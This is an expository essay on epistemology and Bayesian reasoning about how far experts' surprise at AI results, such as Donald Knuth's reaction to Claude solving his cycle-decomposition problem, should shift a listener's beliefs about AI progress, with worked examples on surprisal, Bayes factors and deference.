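# Expert surprise and deference in judging AI capabilities

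## What is an expert's surprise, and why might it matter to anyone else?

Many people learn about a new result in artificial intelligence (AI) through someone else's reaction to it. A mathematician calls a proof astonishing, or a computer scientist admits to a change of mind, and readers who cannot check the work must decide whether and how much to change their own minds. Philosophers treat this as a problem of deference, which means letting another person's opinion replace or shift one's own because of who holds it rather than because one has checked the reasons. Psychologists and statisticians approach it through research on advice, forecasting and surprise. Few readers can judge the newest results directly. After AI proved a long-standing mathematical hypothesis in November 2026, Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever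 understand the discovery.

A smaller case from earlier that year shows the difficulty. Donald Knuth is an emeritus professor at Stanford who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard work on algorithms. On 28 February 2026 he wrote a short note, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), that begins "Shock! Shock!" In it he explained that he had learned the day before that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

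The problem starts with a grid of m × m × m points. Three one-way arrows lead out of each point, each adding 1 to a different one of its three coordinates and wrapping round from the last value to the first. The task is to find a general rule, for every m greater than 2, that sorts all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. A general rule therefore probably existed, but neither had found it.

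Stappers gave the problem to Claude, told it to record its progress after every trial, and restarted it when it stopped on random errors. About an hour into the session, on its 31st exploration, the model produced a short program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program on every odd m up to 101, and it worked each time. Knuth then wrote a proof that it works for all odd m, and Kim Morrison translated the proof into Lean, a computer language that lets software check each step of an argument. Claude got stuck on even values of m, and in the end it could not even write and run its test programs correctly. Within days, other people using OpenAI's models had a construction and a proof for the even case.

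A reader who skips all the mathematics can still learn that competent people checked the result and that Knuth, who has decades of experience with such problems, had not expected it. That alone was news to some readers. One writer for TUG, the users' group for Knuth's typesetting system TeX, remarked on having had "no idea until then" that a language model could reason in this way. But the reader does not learn how unlikely Knuth had thought such a success was, which opinions he meant to revise, or what he would replace them with.

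### Three meanings of "I was surprised"

Someone who reports surprise at a result may mean that they had given it a low probability, that the possibility had never occurred to them, or only that they felt astonished when they saw it. In conversation people mix these meanings, usually without consequence. But the difference matters to a listener deciding how much to change their own view, because of the three, only a probability is a definite quantity.

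Knuth's "Shock! Shock!" reports a feeling, and his earlier writing shows how hard feelings are to compare. In April 2023 he had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT. Knuth (2023) called the answers extremely impressive, "sometimes astonishingly so", though he also found an invented letter by Churchill and an almost wholly wrong description of a novel. He decided to leave the subject to others, calling it "emphatically not for me". Yet his news page, *Recent News* (2026), announces the grid problem episode under the heading that AI "greatly surprised me for the first time". In retrospect, then, he did not count the answers he had found astonishing in 2023 as a great surprise. If even one careful writer does not use such words consistently, there is little hope of comparing the words of several.

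Knuth also seems not to have considered the possibility. He credited Stappers with the "gumption" to put the question to Claude, which suggests that he had not thought of trying it himself. The abstract for his December lecture, on Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new AI tools as "unthinkable five years ago". An expert who never considered a possibility never assigned it a probability. If they later say "I would have given it 5%", they are reconstructing the figure when they already know the answer.

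Such reconstructions are unreliable even when the person did hold an opinion beforehand. The main error is hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how much they had expected it. In the classic demonstration, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were before Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir later reported the reverse for outcomes that people found very surprising, where people seemed to conclude that they could never have expected them. Because the error can run in either direction, a listener cannot correct a remembered surprise by adding a standard amount to it.

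A written forecast avoids the problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 blog post, has an example of each kind of evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that year that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, but no one can say by how much. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, wrote down his expectations in 2021, when the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. He doubted that his range for 2025 would have included 50%, even at the top end. A model scored 50% in June 2022. We can therefore date Steinhardt's surprise and roughly measure it without relying on his memory. Unfortunately, as Planned Obsolescence also notes, machine learning researchers rarely record predictions.

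### Putting a number on it

Measuring surprise requires treating a probability as a degree of belief, or, as *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* puts it, the state of knowledge of an uncertain observer. Two people can give the same event different probabilities without either being mistaken, since they may know different things. The probability a person gives a claim before taking in some evidence is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior.

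The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you wake up thinking there is a 20% chance it rained in the night, and then see that the pavement is wet. Rain would leave the pavement wet 90% of the time. Without rain, it would be wet only 15% of the time, say because somebody had washed it. The Bayes factor is 90/15, or 6. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 6 gives 6:4, so the probability of rain rises from 20% to 60%. If the pavement were just as likely to be wet without rain, the Bayes factor would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

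Surprisal is one measure of how surprising an event is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the event had beforehand, and *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) gives the formula under the name Shannon surprise. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit, one with 10% about 3.3 bits, and one with 1% about 6.6 bits, which is roughly as surprising as six or seven heads in a row from a fair coin. The wet pavement had a probability of 30% (0.2 × 0.9 for rain plus 0.8 × 0.15 for no rain), so its surprisal was about 1.7 bits. An expert might say "I was very surprised" about both the 10% event and the 1% event, though the second was ten times less likely.

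However, an observation can add surprisal without changing your opinion on the question at hand. Suppose a leaf is lying in one exact spot on the wet pavement, and the chance of this was one in a thousand whether or not it had rained. The surprisal of the whole scene rises by about 10 bits, but the probability you give to rain stays at 60%. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) criticizes Shannon's measure more generally for using "unlikely" as a stand-in for "unexpected".

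Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a measure without this property. Their "Bayesian surprise" is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after the evidence. Each hypothesis contributes its posterior multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to its prior, and the surprise is the sum of these contributions. For the wet pavement this gives 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.8), or about 0.55 bits, and the leaf adds nothing. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells Itti and Baldi's example of a television showing random static. The static is surprising when it first appears. After that, each new pattern of dots is still very improbable, but the viewer learns nothing more from it.

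These are two of many proposals. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) counted 18 mathematical definitions in research on brain and behaviour and found no consensus among them. Their opening example is a person who trusts a forecast of sun and opens the curtains on fresh snow. The person may be surprised because the expectation was wrong or because the forecast now deserves less trust. Similarly, someone who trusted an expert's view of AI and then hears that the expert is shocked could be surprised because their own expectation was wrong or because the expert now deserves less trust.

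In these terms, the most useful words in Knuth's note may be the offhand ones about revising his opinions, because they describe a change in belief, while "Shock! Shock!" could in principle describe a reaction to something as inconsequential as the leaf. Still, he didn't say how large the change was, and "one of these days" leaves it unclear whether it had happened yet.

Numbers help a listener only if the expert's probabilities can be trusted. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. A hundred such forecasts should produce about ten surprises of 3.3 bits each, so a single surprise is not a sign of a bad forecaster.

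A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, one who announces "30%" every morning is both. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the weather. Knuth's views on AI can't be scored this way because he published opinions about it but no forecasts.

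### What the listener wants to know

Readers of a report like Knuth's may want to know whether the result is real, how capable AI systems are now, how fast they will improve, or what the consequences for society will be. His surprise is more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

Knuth's surprise adds almost nothing to the evidence that the result is real. That evidence is Knuth's proof and the mechanical check that Morrison's version passed, and both would be just as strong if Knuth had not been surprised. Before a result is checked, an expert's surprise is, if anything, a reason for caution, because a result that looked improbable may be a mistake. The later history of the even case shows that the word "solved" can need careful use. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, a later search found a much simpler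 rule for even m. A computer confirmed the new rule up to m = 2000, but at that point only the first rule had a general proof.

An expert's surprise is most useful for judging what a model can do now. Knuth can tell a hard puzzle from an easy one that only looks hard, which an outsider cannot. But it matters what exactly the expert found surprising. When an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks more than fifty years old, the mathematician Noga Alon told Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that "surprisingly, the proof is short". His surprise was about the problem, and it might even lower one's estimate of the model if anyone could have found the short proof. The scope of the claim matters too. Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, reported on physicists who had settled a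 ten-year-old puzzle with Claude's help, and the headline quotes a changed view of "what these models can achieve in theoretical physics". The quoted view is only about theoretical physics, not law, medicine or even the rest of physics. Knuth's case also has limits, including Stappers's coaching and the failure on even m.

The speed of improvement is harder to judge from an expert's surprise, because the expert may be surprised by how capable the models are and not by how fast they improved. Someone who last looked closely at language models in 2023 and looks again in 2026 sees three years of progress at once, and may be shocked even if the pace was steady. Knuth had said in 2023 that he would leave the subject to others, so part of his shock may reflect how long he had been away. Repeated reports from the same person are more informative. In May 2026 he announced three more surprises, which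 were improvements that GPT-5.4, with human coaching, had found to a note he wrote in 2020. By December the abstract for his lecture described the tools as having been unreliable a year earlier and as now "amazingly helpful". That sequence suggests rapid change over one year in the kind of work he does, but it doesn't predict how much will change in the next.

The answer for society depends on wages, laws and institutions, about which a specialist in algorithms has no special knowledge. But Knuth is the best witness to one small effect. His news page asks readers to stop sending corrections to his books for now, because AI has brought him more than he can handle. *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Knuth told the lecture audience he receives as many as 300 on some days.

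## How far can one expert's surprise move a listener's belief?

Readers learned from Knuth's surprise how improbable the result was given specialists' understanding of the field, which most of them could not have judged alone. How far this should move their beliefs depends on a few numbers, and an example with invented numbers is enough to show how.

Suppose a listener gives a 30% probability to "fast progress", meaning that AI's ability to do research mathematics is growing quickly, and 70% to slow progress. They hear that an AI system has proved a certain theorem and that competent people have checked the proof. If progress is fast, the listener thinks, there was a 0.4 chance of seeing this proof by now, since even quickly improving systems fail at many problems. If progress is slow, the chance depends heavily on how hard the theorem was, which the listener doesn't know, so they guess 0.3.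 The Bayes factor is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, which takes the odds on fast progress from 3:7 to 4:7 and the probability from 30% to 36%.

Now a specialist says they are astonished, because if progress is slow, a proof by now had about a 5% chance. A listener who accepts this replaces the 0.3 with 0.05. The Bayes factor becomes 8, the odds become 24:7, and the probability of fast progress becomes 77%. The listener has learned only that the proof was much less likely under slow progress than they had thought.

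The calculation has to restart from the original 30%. Starting from 36% and multiplying the odds by 8 would give 82%, but it would count the proof twice.

A listener might also trust the specialist's sense of difficulty only halfway. One way to represent this is to use 0.175, the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.05. The answer is then about 49%.

| Chance of the proof if progress is slow | Chance of the proof overall | Bayes factor | Probability of fast progress afterwards |
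|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (listener's guess) | 0.33 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 0.175 (half-way) | 0.24 | 2.3 | 49% |
| 0.05 (specialist's figure) | 0.155 | 8 | 77% |

Half-way trust gives less than 57%, the midpoint of 36% and 77%, because the proof is itself some evidence against the specialist. Half-way trust means starting with a 50% probability that the specialist is right about the difficulty. The proof was improbable either way, but more so if the specialist is right than if the listener's own guess is. Seeing the proof therefore lowers the probability that the specialist is right from 50% to 32%.

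Limited trust also limits how far even the most extreme surprise can move a listener's belief. If the specialist had called the proof impossible under slow progress, a listener who trusted them halfway would put its chance under slow progress at 15%, and their belief would still reach only 53%. With full trust, the specialist's exact figure matters a great deal. The listener would end at 63% if the specialist meant 10%, and at 94% if they meant 1%.

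An expert who says "I would have given it 5%" probably means 5% overall, allowing for some chance that progress was fast. The listener needs the chance if progress was slow, which is lower. Suppose the expert had given fast progress a 10% chance and agreed that the proof would then be 40% likely. Fast progress would account for 4 of the 5 percentage points, so the chance under slow progress was only about 1%. If the expert had ruled out fast progress, the overall chance and the chance under slow progress would both have been 5%.

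### The most that one result can do

There is a simple limit on how much any result can raise the probability of a hypothesis. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H|E) for the probability of H once E is known. The probability that H and E are both true can be worked out in either order:

P(E) × P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H)

Dividing both sides by P(E) × P(H) gives

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

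The left side is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the hypothesis. On the right, P(E|H) is a probability, so it is at most 1 and the factor is at most 1/P(E). A result that the listener thought had a 50% chance can therefore at most double the probability of any hypothesis, and one they gave a 10% chance can raise it at most tenfold.

A result reaches this ceiling only if the hypothesis made it certain, and few hypotheses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses US deaths in 2000 as an example. About 0.87% of Americans alive at the start of that year died during it, and about 6% of Americans were 75 or older. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older could therefore have multiplied the probability that they died that year by at most 16.6. The actual increase was a factor of 9.4, to 8.2%, because only 57% of those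 who died were that old.

In the proof example, a listener who accepts the specialist's figure gives the proof an overall probability of 0.155, so the ceiling is about 6.5. The actual multiple is 2.6, because the proof had only a 0.4 probability under fast progress. The ceiling depends on the listener's P(E), not the expert's. An expert who gave the proof a 5% probability has a ceiling of 20 for their own beliefs. But a listener who gives fast progress a 30% probability, and the proof a 0.4 probability if progress is fast, must give the proof at least 12% overall. This holds whatever the expert says about slow progress, so the listener cannot consistently be as surprised as the expert was.

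The ceiling applies only to rises in probability. The same result can reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero if the hypothesis ruled that result out. The ceiling also doesn't apply to odds. A result with a probability of 50% can raise a hypothesis from 50% to 100%, which doubles its probability but makes its odds infinite.

A hypothesis can also remain improbable after evidence multiplies its probability several times. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, distinguish evidence that increases the support for a hypothesis from evidence that leaves it well supported overall. Their example is a positive AIDS test that is still more likely to be a false alarm. A listener who began with only 2% on fast progress and accepted the specialist's 0.05 would end at 14%, seven times the starting probability, and could still reasonably bet on slow progress.

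At the other end, a listener who already expected the result can change their belief only a little. If they gave the proof a 90% chance, their belief in fast progress can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, from 30% to 33%, for example. But it matters why they expected the result. If they had watched AI systems prove comparable theorems for months, they knew something the astonished expert did not, and they learn mostly that the expert had not been watching. If they simply assumed that computers are good at mathematics, their 90% rested on ignorance of how hard the theorem was. The expert has now supplied that information, so they should redo the calculation with the expert's figure, as the first listener did.

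### Surprising results that favour nothing in particular

Very improbable events are often not evidence about any interesting question. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) uses the example of whether John's lottery win is evidence against the theory that the lottery was fair. If John has no connection to anyone who could have cheated, his win was about as improbable in a rigged draw as in a fair one, so it is no evidence of cheating. If his sister ran the lottery, his win is evidence of cheating because it would be more likely in a rigged draw.

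According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, surprising evidence significantly supports a hypothesis if it would not have surprised someone who knew the hypothesis was true.

The proof example could fail this condition. It lowered the chance of the proof under slow progress from 0.3 to 0.05 but left the chance under fast progress at 0.4. A theorem that is harder than the listener thought may be harder for quickly improving systems too. If both chances were six times smaller than the listener thought, they would be 0.067 under fast progress and 0.05 under slow progress. The Bayes factor would be back at 1.3, and the listener would stay at 36% even while believing everything the specialist said. So the listener needs to know both how surprised the expert was and whether the expert would have been much less surprised if they had thought AI was improving quickly.

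Sometimes the best explanation is one that neither hypothesis includes. The system might have found the proof in an obscure paper, or a human collaborator might have supplied the main idea. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013), which is about when to revise a probability model, treats improbable evidence as a reason to consider revision but notes that improbable events sometimes occur even when the model is correct. It suggests looking for a rare explanation that the model already allows, and then for separate evidence of that explanation. For an AI proof, this would mean reading the record of the session or searching the older literature.

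Details of this kind can reverse the effect of a headline. Okasha and Thébault give an example in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* Five guests leave a dinner party, and a scientist wants to test the theory that each of them takes someone else's hat. The first four guests have taken the wrong hats, which supports the theory. The scientist then learns that guests 1 and 2 swapped hats, as did guests 3 and 4. The only hat left for the fifth guest is their own, so the theory is false. If the scientist had stopped at the true report that four guests took the wrong hats, they would have become more confident in a false theory.

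Okasha and Thébault argue that one must update on the strongest thing one has learned, not on a convenient part of it. "An expert was shocked that AI solved an open problem" is one such part of Knuth's note, which also describes Stappers's restarts and the failure on even m.

### When the expert is not surprised

If an expert's surprise is evidence for fast progress, an expert's lack of surprise must be evidence against it. This follows from a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. H is either true together with E or true without it, so

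P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The right side is the average of the two probabilities the listener might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. It has to equal the probability they have now. If one outcome would raise their belief, the other must lower it.

Suppose the listener has accepted the specialist's 0.05 but doesn't yet know whether the proof exists. There is a 15.5% chance that it does, which should raise their belief from 30% to 77%, and an 84.5% chance that it doesn't, which should lower it to 21%. The possible rise is 47 points and the possible fall is about 9, and they cancel when weighted by their chances. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes this balance between a small chance of strong evidence and a large chance of weak evidence in the other direction.

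A listener's belief in fast progress can fall a long way when a confidently expected success doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks the probability that an AI system will prove a particular conjecture this year is 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. If the listener starts out 30% confident that progress is fast, a proof should raise that to 56%, and a year without one should lower it to 6%. But a proof makes news and nobody announces the lack of one, so a listener who doesn't keep track of what they expected will notice the successes and miss most of the failures.

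The same rule applies to the expert's reaction once everyone knows about the proof. The listener's original guess of 0.3 was an average over how hard the theorem might be. Suppose they thought there was a 2 in 7 chance that it was hard, in which case the proof had a 0.05 chance under slow progress. Otherwise it was routine, and the proof had a 0.4 chance whether progress was fast or slow. Under slow progress, the weighted average is 0.3. After learning of the proof, the listener moves to 36% and also thinks the theorem is more likely to be routine, because systems prove routine theorems more often. The chance that it was hard falls from 29% to 13%.

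Suppose for simplicity that the expert then reacts with surprise if and only if the theorem was hard. If the expert is surprised (a 13% chance), the listener's belief rises to 77%. If the expert is not surprised (an 87% chance), it falls back to 30%, where it was before the listener heard of the proof. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 36%.

An expert's lack of surprise at an AI result should lower a listener's estimate of AI progress, though by less than surprise would raise it. A listener who updates only when experts are surprised will become steadily more confident that progress is fast, even if it is slow. Listeners are especially likely to make this mistake because unsurprised experts have little reason to write anything.

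In the calculation, the expert was unsurprised because the theorem was routine. But an expert may also be unsurprised because they had long believed that AI was improving quickly and expected it to reach hard theorems about now. Their lack of surprise is then no evidence that the theorem was easy. The listener instead learns the expert's opinion about AI progress, which may be a good reason for the listener to raise their own probability, but a different reason from the one in the calculation. The listener should therefore ask an unsurprised expert whether they thought the theorem was easy or already expected AI to prove hard theorems.

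It is a mistake to count both an expert's surprise and an expert's calm as support for the same claim, because they cannot both raise its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation takes an example of this mistake from Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist is asked about a father suspected of abusing his child. If the child reports abuse, the psychiatrist says this confirms the father's guilt. If the child reports none, the psychiatrist says this confirms it too, because violence must have frightened the child into denial. The entry calls this kind of judgement "heads I win, tails you lose". Somebody might make the same mistake by reading an expert's shock as proof that AI is racing ahead, and an expert's calm as proof that its advance is now so obvious that it shocks nobody, though either reading could be right in a particular case.

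The earlier ceiling also implies that if a result would multiply your probability tenfold, you cannot have given that result more than a 10% chance. Someone who puts fast progress at 5% but thinks next year's models will quite likely bring them to 50% therefore already holds inconsistent beliefs. This check matters most when experts are repeatedly surprised in the same direction, since a listener may begin to foresee the next surprise.

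### Whose surprise counts?

Philosophers of science have long held that a theory gains more support when a surprising prediction comes true than when an unsurprising one does. Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence*, illustrates this with Einstein's special theory of relativity. The theory predicts that clocks moving close to the speed of light run measurably slow, and that slowly moving clocks seem to keep normal time. Physicists have verified both predictions, but only the first seems like impressive support, because everybody already expected the second.

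The principle grew out of a tradition in which scientists deduce predictions from a theory and count each true one in its favour. Carl Hempel was among its best-known twentieth-century advocates. That account doesn't explain why some true predictions count for more than others. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whose 2006 book Okasha and Thébault quote, argued that Bayes' theorem explains why true predictions count at all. The theorem also explains why some count for more. If a theory makes two predictions with equal confidence, P(E|H) is the same for both, and the one with the smaller P(E) raises the theory's probability more if it comes true. If the theory guarantees the prediction, the theory's probability is multiplied by exactly 1/P(E), the ceiling above.

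In Horwich's example it hardly matters whose P(E) is used, because physicists shared most of their background knowledge and nearly all of them would have been surprised by a slow-running clock. With AI results, the expert may be amazed while one listener fully expected the result and another has no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives the usual Bayesian answer, that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a particular person's beliefs. The P(E) in a listener's calculation is therefore the listener's own. An expert's surprise enters the calculation only indirectly, as evidence about what the listener's P(E) should have been, and it matters to the extent that the expert knew more than the listener about how difficult the result was to achieve.

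This answer runs into what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. By the time an expert reports surprise at a result, everybody knows that the result happened, so its probability is now 1. The ceiling is then also 1, and the result apparently can't support anything any more. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known for decades that it shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. When Einstein derived the shift from general relativity, physicists took this as strong support for his theory, although the observation was not new.

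One response is to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing the result. The encyclopedia's entry on confirmation describes this approach and its main rival, which holds that the probability of the result under each hypothesis can be fixed regardless of whether anyone has seen it. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* denies there was ever a real problem. It argues that scientists were comparing two theories, and that the shift mattered because it was almost certain under Einstein's theory and not under Newton's. The listener in the example also compared two hypotheses, using 0.4 and 0.05, after the proof was public.

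The practical difficulty is hindsight bias. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* warns that people can fit a theory to old evidence and then overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence. A believer in fast progress who has just read about the proof may say that fast progress gave it a probability of 0.9, when a week earlier they would have said 0.4. If the specialist's probability stays at 0.05, that change raises the listener's answer from 77% to 89%.

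## Should a listener copy the expert's conclusion, or only the expert's change of mind?

In the earlier example, the listener took one number from the specialist, the chance of the proof if progress was slow, and calculated the rest alone. Experts rarely offer that number and are more likely to describe a change of mind. Suppose the proof raised an expert's probability of fast progress from 5% to 20%, and the listener put it at 30% before hearing about the proof or the expert.

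The listener could copy the expert's conclusion and move to 20%, but this would lower their confidence in fast progress even though the expert's had just quadrupled. Or they could copy the expert's change of mind. The expert's odds went from 1:19 to 1:4, a Bayes factor of 19/4, or 4.75. Multiplying the listener's odds of 3:7 by 4.75 gives 14.25:7, a probability of 67%.

Either answer can be right, depending on why the expert and the listener started with different estimates. If the expert's 5% came from years of watching AI systems fail at mathematics, and the listener's 30% came from a few headlines, the listener should copy the expert's conclusion and end up near 20%. If the listener had good reasons for the 30% that the expert had never considered, they should keep those reasons and use the expert's change of mind only to judge how strong the new evidence is.

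### Experts who know more and experts who judge better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished database experts, who have evidence that the listener lacks, from analyst experts, who are better at judging what evidence supports. An employee of an AI company who has seen unreleased test results is a database expert, even if they interpret the results no better than the listener. A mathematician who has read the same published proof as everyone else, but can tell how hard it was to find, is an analyst expert.

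Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give a formula for learning from a database expert whose starting point the listener knows:

new odds = listener's odds × expert's new odds ÷ expert's old odds

Dividing the expert's new odds by their old odds removes the expert's initial opinion and leaves only the effect of the evidence. The listener can then end up exactly where they would have been if they had examined the evidence themselves, even if they never learn what it was. This requires that both people agree on how probable the expert's evidence would be under each hypothesis, and that the expert's evidence be independent of the listener's, given either hypothesis. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove the result for hypotheses about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, where everyone can agree on how probable a run of ten heads would be.

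"Fast progress" is much vaguer than the bias of a coin, and the factor of 4.75 depends on the expert's opinion of how hard the theorem was. A listener who copies the change is therefore still trusting the expert's analysis of this one proof, while one who copies the conclusion is also trusting the expert's view of everything that came before it. This is a good reason to copy only the change when the expert's knowledge is narrow. A mathematician who has paid little attention to AI may be an excellent judge of one theorem, but their earlier estimate of 5% deserves no special weight.

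Copying the expert's conclusion is better when the expert already has all the listener's evidence and weighs it at least as well. The expert has then already accounted for everything behind the listener's 30%.

Copying the change also requires the listener to know where the expert started, and experts usually report this from memory, which hindsight may have distorted. If the expert remembers starting at 5% but was really at 10%, the Bayes factor is only 2.25 and the listener should end at 49%. If the expert was really at 2%, the factor is 12.25 and the listener should end at 84%. The expert's present opinion of 20% avoids this problem because the expert doesn't have to recall it from the past.

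As in the earlier example, the listener must also avoid counting the proof twice. If they moved from 20% to 30% when they read about the proof, their 30% already includes it. They should multiply the odds at 20% instead, which gives 54% rather than 67%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a similar problem with shared evidence. Polls have made you 70% confident that most voters favour a certain party, and you meet a rational person who is 80% confident. If that person has seen your polls and some others, you should join them at 80%. If they have seen entirely different polls, you should go above 80%, because together you have more data than either of you had alone. If you both started at 50% and the polls are independent, the formula gives 90%.

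### When can a listener simply match the expert?

Philosophers have tried to work out exactly what it means to defer to someone's conclusions. The simplest principle is Reflection. If R stands for a full set of probabilities that the expert might hold, Reflection requires

P(A | the expert's probabilities are R) = R(A)

for every claim A. A listener who learns that the expert gives fast progress 20% moves to 20%, whatever they thought before. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, shows that it makes no practical difference whether the listener matches the expert one claim at a time or adopts all the expert's probabilities at once. The exceptions all belong to one contrived type of case.

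Reflection fails for experts who are unsure of their own reliability, whom Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose a listener wants to follow whichever of two researchers, Ana and Ben, is the better judge of AI, but does not know which of them that is. Ana is 70% confident that she is the better judge, and Ben is 60% confident that he is. If the listener supposes that Ana is the better judge, they must be 100% confident, under that supposition, that she is. But Reflection requires them, under the same supposition, to adopt Ana's opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the better judge. The listener cannot be both 100% and 70% confident of the same claim, so they cannot follow Reflection, even though a little self-doubt hardly makes Ana unfit to follow.

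Several philosophers have responded with a repair known as New Reflection:

P(A | the expert's probabilities are R) = R(A | the expert's probabilities are R)

The listener adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. If Ana learned that she was the better judge, she would be 100% confident of it, so the contradiction disappears.

New Reflection also allows a listener to defer to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose the better judge, whether Ana or Ben, is 80% confident that the other is better. After learning which of them is better, that researcher would be certain of it, so a listener who is undecided between Ana and Ben satisfies New Reflection. But if the listener let the better judge place a £1 bet at even odds on which of them was better, the listener would lose £1 every time. Dorst and colleagues call such an adviser an anti-expert. New Reflection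 allows anti-experts because it places almost no limits on what the expert believes before the correction.

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. The goals are still yours, and the arrangement is like giving the expert power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

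your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

and the same holds with "at most" in both places. If you learn that the expert expects AI to solve at least ten open problems next year, for example, you should expect at least ten too. A listener who is undecided between Ana and Ben can totally trust the better judge in the original example, because whoever it is will be closer to the truth than the listener is. The anti-expert fails the test.

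A listener can trust the expert in this way about the probability of each claim and still have good reason not to delegate decisions to them. Dorst and colleagues show this with a case that has three possibilities. A gamble pays 29 in one possibility and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The expert would accept the gamble under any of the opinions they might hold, but the listener expects to lose 0.26 on it. Total Trust rules this out because it also covers the expert's estimate of what the gamble is worth.

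Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure. Expecting a better Brier score alone is not enough. Total Trust also requires your opinion to be a weighted average of the opinions you think the expert might hold. A listener who stays at 30% while being sure that the expert's figure is 20% or lower therefore does not have Total Trust in the expert. A listener who would regularly go to 67% on hearing an expert say 20% does not have it either, and is deferring to the expert about the strength of the evidence but not about fast progress.

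### An overconfident adviser can still be worth following

Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects. When trust covers a single subject, it can be right to prefer the expert's probabilities to your own without ever matching them exactly. Dorst and colleagues give a small numerical example that can be applied to a specialist who predicts whether AI will solve each of a series of open problems within a year. The listener knows the specialist's record but cannot tell the problems apart.

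| Specialist's probability | Share of problems | How often AI solves them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | one quarter | always |
| 60% | one half | half the time |
| 0% | one quarter | never |

The specialist is overconfident, because AI solves only 50% of the problems they give a 60% chance. But they are far better than the listener at telling likely successes from likely failures, because the listener gives every problem a 50% chance. The listener's probability should rise to 67% on learning that the specialist's figure is at least 60%, and fall to 33% on learning that it is at most 60%, so the specialist passes the test for trust on this subject.

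Suppose somebody offers a bet on each problem that pays £45 if AI solves it and costs £55 if not. A listener who relies on their own 50% estimate would expect to lose £5 per bet, so they decline every one. If they let the specialist decide, the specialist accepts whenever the specialist's estimate is 100% or 60%. The bets accepted at 60% lose £5 on average, but those accepted at 100% win £45, and the listener gains an average of £8.75 per problem over all the problems. Whatever the stakes, the listener does at least as well by delegating as by relying on their own estimate.

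The listener can do better still by hearing the specialist's figure and correcting it. They would treat 60% as 50%, decline those bets and gain an average of £11.25. But this correction works only because the listener knows how often AI solves the problems the specialist puts at 60%. A listener who only suspects that specialists exaggerate might correct the wrong figures, and would then be better off delegating.

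### How can two people at 70% justify more than 70%?

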